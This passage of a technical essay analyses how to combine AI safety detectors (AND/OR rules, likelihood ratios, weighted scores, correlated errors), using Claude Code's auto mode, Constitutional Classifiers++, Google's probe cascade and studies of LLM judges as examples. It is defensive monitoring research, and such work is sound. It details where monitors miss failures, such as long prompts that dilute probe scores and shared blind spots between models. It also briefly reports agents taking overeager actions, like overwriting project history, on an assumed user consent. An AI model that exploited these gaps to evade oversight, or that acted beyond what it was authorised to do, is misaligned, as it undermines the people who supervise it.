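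These figures give the reasoning check's own error rates. The quick filter flagged 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and 40 remained flagged after the check, so the check kept 4.7% of the false alarms. The quick filter caught 93.4% of the overeager actions, and 83% of all overeager actions remained flagged after the check, so the check kept 88.9% (83 / 93.4) of the correct flags and removed the other 11.1%.

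| | Harmless actions flagged | Overeager actions flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick filter, on all actions | 8.5% | 93.4% | 11 |
| Reasoning check, on actions the filter flagged | 4.7% | 88.9% | 19 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 208 |

The likelihood ratios can be multiplied here even if the two stages are not independent, because the check's rates come only from actions that the filter already flagged. For the same reason, these rates do not show how the check would perform by itself. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative. The two stages of auto mode probably tend to agree, since they share a model and nearly all of their input. If the reasoning check ran on every action, it would probably catch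 less than 88.9% of the overeager ones and flag far less than 4.7% of the harmless ones.

Applied to the running example, the quick filter alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions and 93 failures a day. Both stages together would block about 4,000 harmless actions and 83 failures. The reasoning check would prevent about 7,800 false blocks for each additional failure it let through. That looks like a good trade for a coding assistant, though perhaps not for an agent that controls a power grid. The estimate of additional failures let through is rough because it comes from about five of the 52 actions.

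Anthropic examined the misses and found that the model had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning does not necessarily prevent this error, since it gives the model more opportunity to find something that resembles consent. The results on 1,000 synthetic data leaks are consistent with this explanation. The reasoning check dismissed only about 4% of the correct flags on those leaks, raising the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, whereas it dismissed 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions.

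### The weakest member of an AND rule

An AND rule flags only the failures that every detector flags, so its recall can never be higher than that of the detector with the lowest recall, whether or not the detectors are independent. Recall also falls as the operator adds detectors. With five independent detectors that each have 80% recall, the rule would flag only 33% of failures.

The steps before auto mode's quick filter also count as members, because an action that runs under the permission rules or as a project edit never reaches the model. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts that made clear what the user wanted but left the permitted scope or the risk unclear. Of the agents' 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were project edits that skipped the model. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked.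 The miss rate was 92.9% on clean-up tasks, where agents often edited files directly because the expected command-line tool was unavailable.

The model also performed poorly on the 160 actions that did reach it, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagging 31.9% of the harmless ones. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, which means that on these tasks it gave essentially no information about whether an action was dangerous. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

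A filter can also become the weakest member when a new kind of failure appears. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied systems in which a fast detector screens web requests and sends suspicious ones to a slower examiner. They trained one such detector, a small language model called ModernBERT, on several families of attack but left one out. When they left out path traversal, in which an attacker tries to read files outside a website's folder, ModernBERT sent the examiner only 50% to 81% of those attacks, depending on the training run. It sent nearly all of them when its training included that family. Improving the examiner would not recover the attacks that the filter missed.

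### False alarms under an OR rule

An OR rule has the opposite weakness. Its false-positive rate is at least that of its noisiest detector and can reach the sum of all its detectors' rates. Ten independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless actions would together flag 9.6% of them, or about 96,000 a day in the running example. An operator who adds a detector for every new concern can therefore overwhelm the reviewers even if each detector looks acceptable by itself.

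The OR rule is still the natural choice when the detectors are built to catch different things. Böttcher and colleagues use the example of separate tests for influenza A and influenza B, where a patient has influenza if either test is correctly positive. An operator with one detector for data leaks and another for destructive commands would catch almost nothing by requiring both to flag the same action. The OR rule also suits systems in which a false alarm does little harm, such as one that only triggers a further automated check. A group of detectors joined by OR can serve as the filter in a longer AND sequence.

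### Comparing rules at the same false-positive rate

In the running example, the OR rule has 94% recall and the AND rule has 56%, but the OR rule also flags 149 times as many harmless actions. Almost any detector can reach higher recall if it is allowed that many more false alarms, so these figures don't show that the OR rule is better at finding failures. Comparing recall is fair only when both rules have the same overall false-positive rate.

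Which rule is better depends on how much recall each detector keeps at very low false-positive rates. Under the AND rule, A can flag 1% of harmless actions and B can flag 2% while the overall false-positive rate stays at 0.02%. Under the OR rule, the 0.02% has to be divided between them, for example by raising both thresholds until each detector flags only 0.01%. If A still caught 40% of failures at that threshold and B caught 30%, the OR rule would catch 58%, slightly more than the AND rule. If they caught only 20% and 10%, it would catch 28%.

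Auto mode's published results leave the same question open. The fair test of the reasoning check would be to tune the quick filter to flag 0.4% of harmless actions by itself, then count the overeager actions it still caught. Anthropic did not report this. Randomly discarding the filter's flags until it flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions would reduce its recall to 4.4%, far below the 83% that the two stages achieve together, but a well-chosen threshold would probably do much better.

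A later improvement to auto mode is hard to judge for a similar reason. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had given the model more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not give a false-positive rate for this change, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

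Kisielewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by letting every detector pass on the same share of harmless requests. When that share was 5%, two commercial models called Jev and Clef looked about equally good, each passing on at least 97.6% of every attack family. At 0.1%, Jev passed on 82% to 97% of each family and Clef passed on 68% to 91%.

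## Combining scores instead of votes

The AND and OR rules use only the detectors' verdicts, so they treat a score just above a threshold the same as one far above it. If an operator instead combines the scores and sets one threshold on the result, a high score from one detector can make up for a low score from another.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

For any given false-positive rate, there is a best way to combine the detectors' outputs. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found it while studying how to choose between two hypotheses, which here are that an item is a failure and that it is harmless. Let x stand for everything the detectors output about an item, whether verdicts or scores. Let p₁(x) be the probability of that output on a failure and p₀(x) its probability on a harmless item. The best rule flags an item when its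 likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff t:

flag if p₁(x) / p₀(x) > t

The operator picks the threshold t that gives the desired false-positive rate. No other rule with the same or a lower false-positive rate has higher recall.

Flagging every item with output x adds p₀(x) to the false-positive rate and p₁(x) to recall, so the likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate. The operator should therefore flag the outputs with the highest ratios first. Suppose another rule has the same false-positive rate but flags a different set of outputs. The outputs it drops all have ratios above t, and the outputs it adds all have ratios of t or less. Both groups have the same total probability on harmless items, say m, so the other rule loses more than t × m of recall and gains at most t × m.

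The lemma also explains the results for yes/no verdicts. In the running example, the likelihood ratio is highest when both detectors flag, followed by when only A flags, when only B flags, and when neither does. Flagging only the top combination is the AND rule, flagging the top two is the same as using detector A alone, and flagging the top three is the OR rule. These are the three efficient rules that Böttcher and colleagues identified for independent tests.

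With so few possible outputs, the operator can choose among only a few false-positive rates. The AND rule produces 256 alerts a day, which leaves reviewers time for another 44. If they used that time on randomly chosen actions that only A flagged, they would find one more failure about every nine days. Scores rank actions much more finely, so the operator can have them review the most suspicious of these actions instead.

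The lemma assumes that p₁ and p₀ are known. Ordinary traffic gives a good estimate of p₀, but p₁ has to be estimated from a handful of failures, and with two detectors it covers every possible pair of scores. Practical methods simplify the problem by making assumptions about how the scores behave.

### Adding up the evidence

The most common simplification is conditional independence. The likelihood ratios of the separate scores then multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a score a from detector A and a score b from detector B:

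log LR(a, b) = log LR_A(a) + log LR_B(b)

The operator now needs to know only how each detector's scores behave separately, which takes far fewer failures to estimate.

The sum becomes simpler still if the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). Suppose that a detector's scores have a mean of 0 on harmless items and d on failures, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The log likelihood ratio of a score s is then a straight line:

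log LR(s) = d × s − d² / 2

Adding two such lines gives a weighted sum of the scores, with each detector's d as its weight. If failures shift one detector's scores by 3 and the other's by 1, the first gets three times the weight. If the detectors are equally good, the weights are equal, and a plain average ranks items in the best possible order.

Many detectors output a probability of failure instead, and averaging probabilities can rank items wrongly. Suppose two independent detectors, calibrated on data that was half failures, give one action probabilities of 99.9% and 50%, and another action 90% and 90%. The second action has the higher average. But probabilities of 99.9%, 90% and 50% correspond to likelihood ratios of 999, 9 and 1. Multiplying each action's ratios gives 999 for the first and 81 for the second, so the first is more likely to be a failure. Engineers avoid this problem by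 averaging *logits*. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and for a well-calibrated detector it equals the log likelihood ratio plus a constant.

An operator with enough labelled examples can learn the weights with *logistic regression*, which fits this equation:

log odds of failure = w₀ + w_A × a + w_B × b

The method chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and w₀ accounts for the base rate. It doesn't assume the detectors are independent. If B mostly repeats A's evidence, the fitted weights are smaller, so the shared evidence isn't counted twice. But fitting the weights requires labelled failures, which are scarce.

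The regression must also be fitted on scores for examples that the detectors did not train on. A detector usually looks better on its training data than on new data, so weights fitted on its training scores would give it too much influence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation probes that monitor agents, splits the data into parts and fits the combination only on each detector's scores for parts left out of its training.

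### Four rules at the same false-positive rate

To see how much recall the scores can add, suppose that two equally good detectors are conditionally independent, that their scores follow bell curves, and that failures shift both scores up by 2 standard deviations. Each rule uses thresholds that give it an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alerts a day in the running example.

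| Rule | Flags an item if | Recall |
|---|---|---:|
| One detector | its score exceeds 3.09 | 13.8% |
| OR | either score exceeds 3.29 | 18.7% |
| AND | both scores exceed 1.86 | 31.0% |
| Summed score | the two scores add up to more than 4.37 | 39.7% |

Under the OR rule, each detector can flag only 0.05% of harmless items, so its threshold has to be high. Under the AND rule, each can flag 3.2%, because 3.2% of 3.2% is about 0.1%. The sum does better than both because adding the scores increases the failures' shift more than it increases the random variation. The shift doubles from 2 to 4, while the standard deviation rises only from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Failures therefore average 2.83 standard deviations above harmless items on the summed score, compared with 2 on one detector.

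Only the summed score flags an action with scores of 3.0 and 1.5, which has a likelihood ratio of 148. The AND rule flags an action with scores of 2.0 and 2.0, although its ratio is only 55. The OR rule flags one with scores of 3.4 and −1.0, whose ratio is about 2, because the rule doesn't count the second detector's evidence that the action is harmless.

The weights do not need to be exact. If the operator weighted the two detectors 0.55 and 0.45 instead of equally, recall would drop only from 39.7% to 39.1%. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it would be 32.1%, and with 0.8 and 0.2 it would be 25.3%, still well above the 13.8% for one detector.

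Real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially among the highest-scoring harmless items, which determine the threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If one detector sometimes gives harmless items extreme scores, the summed score loses some of its advantage, because a single extreme score can push the total over the threshold.

A better overall ranking also doesn't guarantee higher recall at the threshold in use. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested ways to predict when a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Combining the model's activations with other features gave the largest area under the ROC curve. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable problem families, the combination missed 71.4% of the sensitive ones, while a simpler baseline using the model's uncertainty missed 64.3%. Those percentages match ten and nine misses out of 14, so the difference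 may be a single family.

### When detectors catch different failures

The summed score did best because every failure raised both scores. If there were instead two equally common kinds of failure, and each raised only one detector's score, the OR rule would catch 9.9% of failures, the sum 4.7% and the AND rule 1.8%. The thresholds would stay the same, because they depend only on harmless items. The sum would do worse than a single detector, which would catch 6.9%, because one of the two scores is only noise for each failure and the sum gives it equal weight.

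Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The next table shows recall when some failures raise both scores and the rest raise only one.

| Failures that raise both scores | OR | AND | Summed score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 11.7% | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 16.4% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 18.7% | 31.0% | 39.7% |

The sum outperforms the OR rule once about a fifth of failures raise both scores, and the AND rule outperforms the OR rule once about two fifths do. These break-even points apply only to this example, but they show that the best rule depends on how often the detectors respond to the same failures.

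This result is consistent with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When each failure raises only one score, the scores are no longer independent among failures, since a high score from A suggests a failure that B cannot detect. It is therefore wrong to multiply the likelihood ratios. The correct ratio is the average of the two detectors' ratios, and the larger one usually contributes most of that average, so the best rule flags almost the same items as the OR rule.

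An operator may not know in advance which kinds of failure will occur. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a combination meant for that situation. One detector was a language model trained to recognise unsafe conversations. The other measured how far a conversation's activations lay from those of safe training conversations, so it responded to anything unfamiliar. They wanted to flag conversations that looked either unsafe or unfamiliar, but they combined the scores in a weighted sum:

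combined score = safety score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The weight λ also had to correct for scale, because the distances typically ranged from 50 to 100 while the safety scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not use unfamiliar failures to set λ, so those failures remained a fair test.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the combination raised average recall on seven unfamiliar kinds of failure from 38.8% to 44.8%. Adding a third score, based on how improbable the text was under a language model, raised it to 45.7%. The gain was uneven, and recall on conversations with insecure code never rose above 2%. Feng and colleagues also tried taking the highest score from five similar safety detectors, but recall was only 37.1% because the five gave nearly the same scores.

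The 1% rate applied only to familiar safe conversations. The first combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the safety detector flagged none. If 1% of the harmless actions in the running example looked this unfamiliar, they would add about 9,800 false alerts a day. Feng and colleagues cut the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% by adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined what was familiar, which left average recall at 44.8%. The operator would still have to discover each harmless but unfamiliar kind of traffic, probably from a burst of false alarms.

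### Anthropic's weighted cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ combines scores in a system built for live traffic. Before settling on the design, Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of detectors. They had an activation probe and two fine-tuned language models, one about a third the size of the other, and combined the logits of each pair:

z = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂

They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, then measured how many harmful answers each pair missed in exchanges from paid testers. The pair that missed the fewest was the probe and the larger language model, which together missed far fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two language models helped less, and their scores were more closely correlated.

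This comparison slightly favours the pairs, because Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's α on the test set. Setting α to 0 or 1 leaves only one of the two detectors, so a pair can never score worse on that set than its better member. However, they report that equal weights were close to the best for the pairs that included the probe, so tuning probably explains little of the gain for those pairs.

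The system for live traffic sends about 5.5% of exchanges, those whose probe score exceeds a threshold, to a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × language model and refuses the exchange if the result is too high.

As in an AND rule, an exchange must exceed the probe's threshold to be refused, but above that threshold the two scores can offset each other. For example, a probe logit of 3 and a language-model logit of −1 give a combined score of 1.2. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the reasoning check determines the outcome, regardless of how strongly the quick filter indicated a problem. In a month-long trial, Anthropic's weighted cascade refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the language model.

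Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. In the table, computation is relative to the oldest system, and a "serious weakness" is a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
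| One language model reading whole exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then weighted score | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure, but the evidence for better detection is weaker. Testers found one weakness in the newest system in about 198,000 queries. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. The newest system also refused about 40% more traffic than that cascade, so the two were not compared at the same false-positive rate. Matching the older cascade's performance with an eighth of the computation would still be a substantial improvement.

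### Google's two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues designed a different cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold and flags those whose score is above an upper one. Only prompts between the two thresholds go to a language model, whose verdict replaces the probe's. Unlike Anthropic's system, this cascade can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone, and it doesn't combine the probe's score with the language model's.

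This works best if the probe's lowest and highest scores are reliable and those in the middle are less reliable. To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model classifying every prompt. They then hand over the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts to the probe, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per language-model call avoided. This can even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. For instance, their chosen probe flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, less than half the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

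The results combine several error rates into one weighted test error, in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the chosen probe 2.64%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the exact saving at that setting is unclear.

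The saving is more certain than the improvement in error. Kramár and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals account for chance differences between training runs of the probe and for the limited number of test prompts for the language model. These intervals overlapped at most settings, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about which method is best. They also varied the thresholds on the test data to plot the results, but they do not consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter.

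The ranking also depends on how the metric weights each error. Under the final weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower error than the chosen probe, 2.21% against 2.64%. Under earlier weights, which gave misses a fifth as much importance, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 0.94%. Kramár and colleagues abandoned those weights because they led to very high miss rates.

### Choosing which items get a second score

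An earlier cascade shows how much depends on which items go to the detector that uses more compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. Averaging worked more consistently than keeping the higher score or replacing the probe's score with the language model's. The cascade often matched the area under the ROC curve from running a language model on every conversation, while using a third to a half of the compute. It did not beat the strongest language model they tested.

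McKenzie and colleagues used test sets in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable place to find uncertain cases. When failures are rare, the median item is almost certainly harmless. If one of the detectors with bell-shaped scores ranked the million daily actions of the running example, the middle 10% would contain only one or two of the 100 failures, while the top 10% would contain about 76. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend sending the middle of the range to the second detector in a deployed system.

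## Overlapping errors among detectors

Most of the combined error rates calculated so far assume that the detectors' errors are conditionally independent. Overlapping errors can greatly change an ensemble's performance, and an operator cannot calculate the overlap from the detectors' individual error rates.

### Best and worst cases

Of the 100 daily failures in the running example, detector A misses 20 and detector B misses 30. If they never miss the same failure, both detectors flag the 50 that neither misses, and at least one flags all 100. If instead B misses everything that A misses, both flag 70 failures and at least one flags 80. Recall therefore lies between 50% and 70% under the AND rule and between 80% and 100% under the OR rule, compared with the 56% and 94% calculated earlier by assuming independence.

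For any two detectors, the limits are:

recall (AND): from max(0, r_A + r_B − 1) to min(r_A, r_B)

recall (OR): from max(r_A, r_B) to min(1, r_A + r_B)

The AND rule's recall is highest when the detectors' misses coincide, which is also when the OR rule's recall is lowest. Adding detectors widens the range of recall possible under the AND rule. With five detectors that each have 80% recall, the combined recall could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. If their misses were independent, it would be 33%.

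The same limits hold for false-positive rates, with f in place of r. In the running example, the rate is between 2% and 3% under the OR rule and between 0% and 1% under the AND rule. The AND rule could therefore produce from 0 to 9,999 false alerts a day, whereas assuming independence gave an estimate of 200. An operator who knows only the individual error rates can forecast the OR rule's false alarms fairly well, but can place the AND rule's precision only between about 0.5% and 100%.

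### The correction for overlap

The exact formulas add one term to those for independent detectors. Let c₁ be the *covariance* of the two verdicts on failures, meaning the share of failures that both detectors flag minus the share that independence predicts. Let c₀ be the same quantity for harmless items. Then:

recall (AND) = r_A × r_B + c₁

recall (OR) = 1 − (1 − r_A) × (1 − r_B) − c₁

false-positive rate (AND) = f_A × f_B + c₀

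false-positive rate (OR) = 1 − (1 − f_A) × (1 − f_B) − c₀

Veterinary researchers use these formulas for serial and parallel testing, for example in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which compares three tests for a bowel infection in sheep.

Covariances are hard to compare between pairs of detectors, so researchers usually report a correlation instead. On failures it is:

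φ₁ = c₁ / √(r_A × (1 − r_A) × r_B × (1 − r_B))

A correlation of 0 means no overlap beyond chance, and 1 means the detectors always agree. In the next table, A and B have the same correlation on failures as on harmless actions.

| Correlation | AND recall | AND false alerts a day | AND precision | OR recall | OR false alerts a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 56% | 200 | 22% | 94% | 29,800 |
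| 0.1 | 58% | 1,600 | 3.5% | 92% | 28,400 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 4,400 | 1.4% | 89% | 25,600 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 7,200 | 0.9% | 85% | 22,800 |
| Largest possible | 70% | 10,000 | 0.7% | 80% | 20,000 |

The AND rule's false alerts are by far the figure most sensitive to overlap. If A and B erred independently, they would both flag the same harmless action only 0.02% of the time, so even a slight tendency to err together produces many more shared false alarms. A correlation of 0.01 would bring the total to about 395 alerts a day, more than the 300 that reviewers can read. At the largest possible overlap, the AND rule is worse than A alone because it raises the same false alarms and catches ten fewer failures.

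An operator with no data on overlap can still test how much it matters. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend recalculating the results for a range of possible covariances. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* represents moderate dependence by setting each covariance halfway between zero and its maximum. At that setting, an AND rule for A and B would have 63% recall and produce about 5,100 false alerts a day.

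### Why failures and harmless items need separate measurements

When detectors A and B tend to flag the same failures, the AND rule catches more failures and the OR rule catches fewer. When they tend to flag the same harmless actions, the AND rule raises more false alarms and the OR rule raises fewer. These two kinds of overlap can have different causes. For example, two detectors might both miss a well-disguised data leak but wrongly flag different kinds of harmless work.

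A single correlation across a mixed test set does not show this, because it does not measure how the detectors err. Even if A and B were conditionally independent, their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.57 on a test set that was half failures, because both detectors work. On live traffic, their correlation would be 0.004, because nearly every item is harmless.

For a repeated stool test for bowel cancer, Fanshawe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the two results among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without. The overlap cancelled the expected gain in sensitivity, but it also reduced false positives. Under the OR rule, 13.6% of patients without cancer tested positive, compared with the 18.9% expected if the two results were independent.

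The estimate for cancer patients was much less certain because there were only ten of them, compared with 1,299 patients without cancer. In a version of the analysis that allowed for cancers missing from the medical records, the 95% interval was 0.07 to 0.93 for patients with cancer and 0.40 to 0.56 for those without. Operators of AI systems face the same imbalance, because ordinary traffic provides enough data to measure c₀ but not c₁.

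### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic's August 2026 study is one of the few with published counts that show how errors overlap. In it, 1,053 paid testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The study changed only the text of one permission prompt in each session, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

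| Who stopped the command | Actual count | Count if errors were independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 137 | 127 |
| Auto mode only | 800 | 810 |
| Tester only | 6 | 16 |
| Neither | 110 | 100 |

The counts expected under independence come from multiplying the overall rates. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands and auto mode missed 116, so if their decisions were independent, the expected number that a tester stopped but auto mode missed would be 1,053 × (143 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053), or about 16.

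Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. Combining the two under an OR rule would therefore have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, recall would have reached 90.5%, so the overlap removed more than 60% of the expected gain.

The correlation between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.09, but the testers caught so few commands that it could not have exceeded 0.14, even if they had caught nothing new. A low correlation can therefore accompany a large loss when one detector has much lower recall than the other. The second detector's recall on the failures that the first one misses is a more useful measure. For A and B in the running example, this recall is 70% if they are independent and about 43% if their correlation on failures is 0.3.

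Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and language models. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for their overlapping errors, because auto mode's block rate stayed flat during a session while the testers' rate fell.

If the testers' results were unrelated to one another, chance would produce an overlap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. But the results may be related. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the testers saw, and if there were only a few, a couple of deceptive ones could account for most of the overlap. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. In real work, developers might catch different commands, which would change the overlap. The counts also do not measure shared false alarms.

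### Shared errors among language models

Many ensembles combine several language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

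Yes/no detectors have only one wrong answer to give, so this measure does not carry over to them directly. The relevant measure for them is how often they are wrong about the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli estimated that independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

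Kohli summarized the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine unanimous independent votes would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

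Stronger models still make overlapping errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two detectors each missed 8% of failures and their misses had that correlation, 4.8% of failures would get past both, compared with 0.6% if their misses were independent.

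An average correlation can also hide a small group of models that fail together. In the same study, a majority of ten open-weight judges chose the wrong response in 319 comparisons. Removing one cluster of judges with similar errors would have corrected 104 of those decisions.

The pattern extends to other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

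These studies are strong evidence against assuming that language models' errors are independent. They are less useful for choosing between AND and OR, because their correlations pool misses and false alarms. None measured detectors on rare failures in live traffic.

### Ways to obtain diversity

The most promising way to reduce overlap is to give detectors different information. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the activation probe's scores correlated less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, and the probe's training labels even came from another fine-tuned language model, so a likely reason for the difference is that the probe uses activations instead of text. The comparison covered only attempted attacks (about 7,000 exchanges), so the probe and the language model may still share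 false alarms.

A probe can also work when the text shows no sign of harmful behavior. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for sabotage and deception, and they performed well even in situations where text-only detectors fail by design. But a probe depends on what the monitored model represents, so a deception probe has nothing to detect if the model does not represent its action as harmful.

Medical tests follow a similar pattern. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers it reasonable to assume conditional independence only for tests that rely on different biology. In the sheep study, two blood tests for antibodies each detected about 18% of infected animals. They mostly detected the same animals, with a covariance of 0.108 out of a possible maximum of about 0.14. A third test looked for the bacterium's DNA in faeces, and *Estimation of the sensitivity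 and specificity of two serum ELISAs* found no evidence that its misses overlapped with those of the blood tests. Combining the DNA test with one blood test under the OR rule raised estimated sensitivity from 48% for the DNA test alone to 57%, almost exactly what would be expected if the two tests were independent.

Using models from different companies does less to reduce overlapping errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that mixing model families did not improve detection when the detectors were equally skilled, and that low correlation between weak detectors was mostly noise.

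Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap more, but the weak models add errors of their own. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of one leading model and one small open-weight model had an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just three leading models from different companies did better, at 93.3%. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three.

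Whether two models come from different companies may be a poor guide to how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much models differ using their written responses. They compressed pairs of responses together, because texts with shared patterns take up less space when combined, and corrected for how often each character occurred. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess overlap in their wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their responses did not predict overlap. The association was modest after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and meaning (a rank correlation of −0.22), but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. An operator could use this measure to shortlist candidate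 detectors without any labelled failures, though nobody has yet shown that it predicts which detectors will miss the same failures.

Easier ways of varying the judges do little to reduce the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues asked the same small models to judge in two different formats, but this did not make the errors more independent on their main dataset. Training a second copy of a judge from a different random starting point added only 0.11 effective votes.

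Training a detector on different data can help if the data covers failures that the other detectors miss. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of activation probe on short prompts and found that it missed 88% of cyberattack requests inside very long prompts. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The operator must know about a gap to fill it, though. And giving every detector in an ensemble the same new data would improve each one without necessarily reducing the overlap in their remaining errors.

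### When conditions change

Error rates and overlaps measured in one setting may not hold in another. For example, two of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini performed similarly on short prompts but failed in opposite ways on harmless and hostile prompts that could run to about a million tokens. The linear probe averages its score over every token, so a brief attack in a very long prompt barely affects the result. The MultiMax probe uses the highest scores it finds anywhere in the prompt, so a long harmless prompt gives it many chances to raise a false alarm.

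The next table shows the published rates for each probe and the rates that the AND and OR rules would have if the probes were conditionally independent.

| | Recall, short prompts | False-positive rate, short prompts | Recall, very long prompts | False-positive rate, very long prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 86.3% | 1.05% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 90.5% | 1.12% | 100% | 82.1% |
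| AND rule | 78.1% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| OR rule | 98.7% | 2.2% | 100% | 82.2% |

On short prompts, either rule could be useful. On very long prompts, the linear probe ruins the AND rule and the MultiMax probe ruins the OR rule, regardless of how much their errors overlap.

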